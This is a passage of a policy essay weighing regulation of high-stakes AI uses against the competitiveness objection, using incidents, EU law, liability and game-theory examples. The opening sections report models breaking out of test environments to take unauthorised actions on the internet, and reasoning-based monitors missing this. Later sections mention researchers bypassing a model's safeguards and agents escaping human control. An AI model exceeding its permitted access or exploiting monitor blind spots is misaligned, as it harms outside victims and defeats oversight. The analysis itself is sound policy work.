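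Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one run in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have reached the internet, and the rate among those that did would then be higher. In ordinary work the rate is probably much lower, because these models were told to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

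When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it's unclear how they would behave in a real case.

Other developers and testers had similar experiences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's September assessment also refers to cybersecurity incidents that other companies had recently disclosed, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

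A rule about uses doesn't cover such cases, because it binds only those who put a model to a restricted use, and here nobody did. If an agent in a security test broke into the grid company's control room, the company would not have installed a model there, and the testers would have used theirs only for an exercise. Laws against hacking are also poorly suited to such cases, because they usually require intent. The victims could sue, but only after the damage. Such cases also count against P4, because a security test is a permitted use, yet the model could have caused a failure in a restricted one.

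Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. That is probably true, but people had already told the models that the environments were isolated, so someone also has to verify it.

Monitoring can help, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged from that reasoning that the environment was a simulation and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that is also a trained model can therefore make the same mistake as the model it watches.

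The grid company can't rely on every AI developer to isolate and monitor its agents properly, so it can protect itself better by isolating its own control network. If that network sends data out through hardware that physically cannot carry anything back, no agent can reach the breakers over that link, however capable it is. Hospitals and banks can't do this because they have to receive messages from outside, so they depend on firewalls and other ordinary security, and on agents rarely trying to get in. If agents carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a hundred million led to an attempted break-in, there would still be ten attempts a day.

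### Barriers that already exist

Some researchers expect models to enter dangerous work slowly, even without a new rule. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies, and that safety concerns make adoption even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite their earlier review of about fifty tools that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these tools used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also discuss a sepsis detector, installed in many American hospitals, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to make hospitals more careful.

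Their evidence is persuasive for systems that an organisation has to buy, test and insure, and Utah's long first phase fits it well. It applies less to chatbots, because a doctor with a phone can skip all of those steps. That is probably why a fifth of British GPs had used one so soon after ChatGPT appeared. The defence department is harder to explain on their account, because it adopted Claude quickly despite being a large organisation that does very dangerous work.

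Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients would have to meet these duties as if it had built the chatbot. The original maker normally has to help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The hospital would then lack much of the information it needed, so the rule could almost amount to a ban on such uses.

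The rule is much weaker when a nurse asks a chatbot about one patient. A single question may not count as a change of purpose, and the authorities would probably never hear about it. The duties also don't take effect until December 2027, and they don't require an assurable design. The rule therefore determines who is responsible for a model but doesn't provide the assurance that P3 requires.

Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. Doctronic has accepted responsibility for its AI's mistakes, and it could probably afford to compensate a patient for a wrongly renewed prescription. Liability works less well for catastrophes. If a company worth £5 billion risks causing £50 billion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has an incentive to spend too little on safety.

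Law is most useful where somebody has to request permission or sign a document. It can therefore control vendors' products, medical pilot programmes and licence applications, and it could control weapons if a legislature were willing to bind its own armed forces. It can do little about someone privately asking a chatbot a question, and even less about an AI agent that breaks into a system. Blocking those two routes requires technical limits on what an operator can do and what a network accepts.

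P3 is therefore plausible for the grid company's breakers, which need no advice and no messages from outside the company. It is much less plausible for the control room, where staff must make some judgements that no guard can check and may ask a chatbot first.

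## Whether the division answers the competitiveness objection

When control-room engineers ask a chatbot for advice, they usually do so because it helps. Anyone who obeys a rule against asking gives up that help, and a company or country that obeys many such rules may give up a great deal.

### Three forms of the objection

The competitiveness objection combines three claims: assurable designs do less than trained models, they cost more or arrive later, and whoever adopts them alone loses to rivals who don't.

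Christiano illustrates the loss of performance with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator for reasons nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, but if they always refuse such designs, they give up everything AI could do only by methods they don't understand. A regulator who allowed only designs that people could fully analyse would always have to refuse them. One who also accepted proofs would lose less, because a proof can show that a design is safe even if nobody understands why it works so well.

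Cost and timing can matter as much as performance. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves so rapidly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project whose AI was twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer. If AI instead transformed the economy over several decades, 100 days would hardly matter, and the cheapest and most capable designs would win.

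Rivals make these losses dangerous as well as expensive. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), he says that opting out of handing decisions to AI is a hard coordination problem as long as nothing else is as efficient.

Researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of making AI do what people want. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay this tax, such as an agreement that everyone will pay it, and reducing it through research. The division is a way of paying the tax, but only on high-stakes uses.

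*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates two kinds of competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead can use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the resulting AI can do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger rejects "do nothing" as a plan because it leaves the world no safer than it would have been by default, even though it causes no catastrophe itself.

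Hubinger compares eleven proposals that all use machine learning, and leaves aside new foundations for AI and global agreements not to build it. The division draws on both, so none of the eleven is quite like it. It makes the performance test easier to pass, because assurable designs have to do only the restricted work. But Hubinger also wants safe AI to reduce existential risk in general, for instance by helping with alignment research, and a verified breaker does very little about a dangerous agent that somebody else builds.

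### What the division saves

Suppose restricted uses account for 5% of AI's value, and assurable designs lose 40% of the value wherever they replace trained models. Society would lose 40% of AI's value if regulators required assurable designs everywhere, but only 2% (40% of 5%) if they required them just in restricted uses. In general, the loss is s × l, where s is the share of AI's value in restricted uses and l is the proportion of that share lost.

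| Rule | Restricted share | Loss in restricted uses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurable designs everywhere | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Restricted uses only | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| The same, with a list four times as long | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Restricted uses only, after trained models double in value and assurable designs stand still | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |

These figures are only illustrative, and it would be hard to replace them with real ones. Christiano warns that when a plan forbids some technique, it is easy to tell that the plan is uncompetitive but very hard to tell by how much. The last row shows how the loss could grow if trained models kept improving. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce, which tends to reduce the loss, at least in jobs that people can specify.

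Even if the total loss is only 2%, the loss inside a restricted use is still 40%. An operator who gets 60 units of value from an assurable design could get 100 by secretly switching to a trained model, a gain of two-thirds. The operator would gain just as much by breaking a rule that covered every use, so the division doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. Its main effect is that inspectors have fewer places to check.

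The loss also falls on a few companies. A firm that makes only control systems for reactors loses 40%, while the country as a whole loses only 2%. The country can afford to compensate the firm, because the unrestricted uses still produce 95 units of value, and a tax of a little over 2% on them would cover the whole loss.

The grid company may not need compensation, because its customers can't switch to another national grid. Suppose trained models would save it £70 million a year and assurable designs would save 40% less. The £28 million difference comes to about £1 a year for each British household. The competitiveness objection therefore has little force for a monopoly like this. P2, the claim that assurable designs can do restricted jobs at a bearable loss, then depends mainly on whether such designs exist for the control room.

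### Where rivalry is strongest

The competitiveness objection is harder to answer in defence, cyber operations and AI research, where being second can do serious harm. Money is much less help to an army that has already lost, for example.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, shows how a moderate disadvantage can become decisive. Each side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If two sides have 100 drones each but one side's are only 60% as effective, that side loses all of its drones while the other still has 100 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 63. The weaker side could have matched its opponent with 129 drones. A rich country might be willing to pay for 29% more drones to get weapons it could trust, though this wouldn't help if the enemy also built more.

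By the standard in P1, control of a lethal weapon clearly belongs on the restricted list. Logistics, translation and most intelligence analysis probably don't, so an army could keep trained models for much of its work. But speed may matter most in the restricted uses. When an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the drone has to choose its own target or fail, and an army with a slower or more cautious design may lose that engagement.

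In cyber operations, the division hurts attackers much more than defenders. Proof suits defence because a verified firewall stops every attack its specification covers. An attacker needs only one method that works, and nobody knows how to specify that an attack will harm only its target. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. An offensive agent could do something similar, so it belongs on the list of high-stakes uses. However, the government that released it would not expect to suffer most of the damage.

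Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers should have to keep the risk of a major national security threat from AI's offensive cyber abilities below one in 100,000. A government that enforced this on its own developers would still face foreign attackers who ignored it. But verified software would make those attackers less effective, so the government has a reason to adopt it even if no other country does. Ammann argues that without a better way to check what AI produces, society will fail to prevent some security incidents and will also miss out on useful applications because it doesn't trust them enough to adopt them. Assurance could therefore be a competitive advantage in cybersecurity.

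AI research is the hardest case. Suppose a laboratory that uses trained models as research assistants doubles the capability of its AI every year, while one limited to assurable tools works at 60% of that speed. After five years the first laboratory has had five doublings and the second three, so a 40% loss of speed has left the second with AI that is 75% less capable. A simple calculation like 40% of 5% leaves out this compounding.

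A delay also matters. If METR's estimate is right that the length of task models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months, it would almost double in the 100 days in Kokotajlo's race.

Whether the division would restrict AI research depends on who writes the list of high-stakes uses. The EU's AI Act leaves AI research off its list of high-risk uses, but a cautious regulator would include it unless someone independently checked each new model. Nobody can yet check the most capable models to the standard the division requires. Including AI research would restrict the activity in which companies and governments most fear falling behind. Leaving it off would do little competitive harm but would permit the work most likely to produce something uncontrollable.

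The 5% in the illustrative sum measures economic value, which can be a poor guide to how strongly people compete over a use. Weapons and AI research might account for a small share of AI's economic value but still determine which country or company controls the rest.

### Withholding a better system

Even without rivals, a restriction can do harm by keeping a better system out of use. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a neural network helped radiologists find 41 more cancers among about 40,000 women. If the result held in a country that screens two million women a year, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 fewer cancers found. The number of deaths would be much smaller, because doctors would find many of these cancers later but still in time to treat them, and some would never have caused harm.

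A supporter of the division could reply that the network might fail in a way the trial didn't reveal. Suppose a faulty update caused the radiologists to miss every cancer for a month before anyone noticed. At the trial's rate, they would miss about 1,000. Even if this happened every year, the programme would still find about 1,000 more cancers a year than without the network. The hospitals would also have kept the scans and could read them again. In this case, withholding the network does more harm than a very bad failure would, so a regulator who demanded a proof would probably be making a mistake.

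The same calculation can go the other way. Suppose a trained controller for the national grid would prevent ten deaths a year from small local outages, but might one day cause a national blackout that killed 1,000 people. If only deaths count, the controller is worth having when the annual probability of such a blackout is below 10/1,000, or 1%. By the 3/T rule, the company would need 300 years without one to show this with 95% confidence. A regulator who refuses the controller accepts ten expected deaths a year to avoid a risk nobody can measure.

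That may be the right choice, but it isn't obviously the cautious one, and the regulator should publish the estimate of ten deaths along with the decision. It would be better to look for a way to avoid both harms, such as a run-time guard that might rule out the national blackout while still letting the controller prevent most of the small outages.

### When every competitor faces the same rule

The usual reply to the competitiveness objection is that a rule binding all competitors puts none of them at a disadvantage. To see when such a rule is needed, suppose two countries must each choose a design for the same dangerous job. A trained model is worth 100 to the country that uses it, and an assurable design is worth 60. Each trained model also causes expected damage of 30 to each country, because an accident would cross the border. The table gives the result for one country.

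| | Neighbour uses an assurable design | Neighbour uses a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Country uses an assurable design | 60 | 30 |
| Country uses a trained model | 70 | 40 |

Whatever its neighbour does, the country gains 10 by choosing the trained model. The neighbour reasons the same way, so each ends up with 40 when each could have had 60. This is the situation Christiano fears, and a binding agreement would solve it.

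The result depends on d, the damage each trained model does to each country. If d is above 40, a trained model does the country using it more harm than good, so each country would reject it even without an agreement. If d is below 20, the two models together do less than 40 of damage to each country, and both countries are better off with them. Countries need an agreement only when d is between 20 and 40. With ten countries, that range widens to between 4 and 40, because each model harms nine other countries.

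If each country alone suffers the harm from accidents its choices cause, no country needs an agreement with the others. This may explain why governments have regulated reactors, aircraft and medicines fairly strictly without first persuading every rival to do the same. Wasil and colleagues note that manufacturers in such industries have to show that the risk is acceptable, and that regulators often require this even for infants' cribs.

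These industries also show how a national rule can bind foreign competitors. An overseas drug company that wants to sell in the United States must satisfy the same regulator as an American one. The Future of Life Institute's tiers work the same way, requiring an AI system to have approval from national authorities wherever people can use it. Such a rule doesn't disadvantage domestic companies in their home market. It may still disadvantage them in countries without the rule, and it doesn't restrict an enemy's weapons, which are never submitted for market approval.

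Competition can also weaken a rule that binds everyone. Boeing and Airbus faced nearly the same standards, but Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to match a new Airbus model, as the US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report on the aircraft. Boeing had classified a fault in one flight-control function as less than catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply, and one faulty sensor could trigger the fault. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

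The Future of Life Institute points out that countries have banned profitable or powerful technologies before, such as human cloning and biological weapons. The ban on biological weapons only partly supports this argument. Most countries have kept to it, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty has no inspection system, and a ban on trained models in weapons would also be hard to inspect because armies keep the details of their weapons secret.

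### What governments did in 2026

Events in the United States in June 2026 suggest that a government will sometimes restrict its own leading AI companies during a race. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, days after their release. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The restrictions ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available, while Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

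OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models. This is the usual competitiveness objection, and it evidently didn't stop the government from acting.

Still, the loss was small. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, and Anthropic could keep developing its models in the meantime. The government also didn't ask for a proof or a bound on the risk. The episode shows that a government will accept a brief loss when it sees a specific threat to its own security, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would accept a permanent loss of 40%.

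The longer-term American arrangement is difficult to judge because the government hasn't published it. The president's executive order on AI oversight describes government vetting, for up to 30 days before release, as voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August and describes it as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Other countries can't easily match a rule they haven't seen, or check that American companies obey it.

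The international evidence mostly favours the objection. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that included testing for biological threats. Lawfare reports that by 2025 the G7's statement on AI was almost entirely about benefits, and that other international forums had changed in the same way. Ammann's doubts about timely agreement on gatekeepers, expressed in May 2026, also led Safeguarded AI to concentrate on making society more resilient instead. This is one programme director's judgement, but Ammann had strong reason to want such an agreement.

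Even an international agreement would come too late for some models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A grid regulator could also still forbid operators to use a published model in a control room, whereas a limit on capability would have to stop people from running copies they already had.

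### Which danger the division addresses

Much of the disagreement about the division comes from two fears. Some people worry mainly about accidents, such as a blackout or a reactor failure, when AI does critical jobs. Others worry that powerful general agents will pursue their own goals and escape human control, whatever job they started with.

The division by use is attractive to people in the first group. Accidents in critical jobs happen in known places, most of which already have regulators. Much of the damage falls on the country that allowed the accident, so its government has reason to act without waiting for rivals. If the restricted uses are a small part of the economy, the government can compensate the companies that lose money. Military uses are a serious exception, but a country could require assurable designs for its grid and reactors even if it couldn't reach an agreement with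 other countries about drones.

Proponents of the division can also argue that it would help against hostile agents. An agent trying to cause a blackout will find it harder to take control of the equipment it needs if breakers, reactors and weapons accept commands only from verified components. A country that has secured its most dangerous systems is safer from agents that other countries build, and it cannot guarantee that protection by limiting capability at home.

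People in the second group reply that an agent doesn't need to control a breaker to do enormous harm. It might persuade people to act for it, help someone design a pathogen, or copy itself to computers that no regulator has listed. On this view, the Future of Life Institute is right to emphasise competence, because a very capable system with goals that differ from ours is dangerous even without malice. Reserving the breakers for assurable designs would then be worthwhile but would leave the main danger in place. The 2026 incidents in which models broke into outsiders' systems during tests support this concern, although those models weren't trying to take control of anything.

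The natural remedy is to restrict powerful agents in every use, but that brings back the competitiveness objection. The capability tiers would take the leading models of late 2026 off the market. Suppose those models provide 60% of AI's value and the permitted substitutes lose 40% of that share. The total loss is then 24%, twelve times the loss under the division by use. The rule would also forbid high autonomy, the feature competitors want most. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* gives competitive economic or political advantage as the main reason developers might build highly autonomous AI despite the risks.

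The Future of Life Institute answers that uncontrollable AI threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does, so a lead in building it would be worth very little. In the two-country example, this would mean that d is above 40. Each country would then stop for its own sake and would also want to stop the other.

This answer works only if governments believe it. If one country puts d at 50 and another puts it at 30, the first will stop and the second will continue, even though both may be honest and careful. The second would also have no reason to join an agreement, because the first is stopping anyway, and the second expects 70 if it continues but only 60 if both stop. The first country could pay the second a little over 10 to stop. But a country that put d at 10 would want more than 30, and it might be the one with the best laboratories. Better evidence about the danger could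 therefore weaken the competitiveness objection more than a cheaper assurable design would.

Supporters of a general limit can openly accept its drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI far more capable than people, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. It concedes that the agreement would sacrifice beneficial uses and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that governments won't adopt it soon. It argues that many people put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that even this chance would justify drastic action.

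A rough calculation partly supports the argument. Let A be the value AI would add to the world and W the value of everything else people have. Giving up 24% of AI's value to remove a 10% risk of losing everything is worthwhile if 0.24A is less than 0.1(A + W), which means A must be below about 0.7W. If the agreement removed only half the risk, A would have to be below about a quarter of W. Including future generations would strengthen the case for the agreement, while including the danger of abuse would weaken it. The calculation also assumes that countries keep to the agreement. A country that stopped alone would bear the whole loss and might hardly reduce the risk.

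Researchers could test part of the disagreement by building an isolated copy of a company's networks, installing verified components in every restricted system, and giving a powerful agent only the access that an office worker has. Security testers could then see whether the agent could cause a blackout or take over the control room. If the agent repeatedly failed, the division by use would look more valuable to people who fear such agents. They would still worry about persuasion and biological weapons, which cannot be tested on a copy of a computer network.
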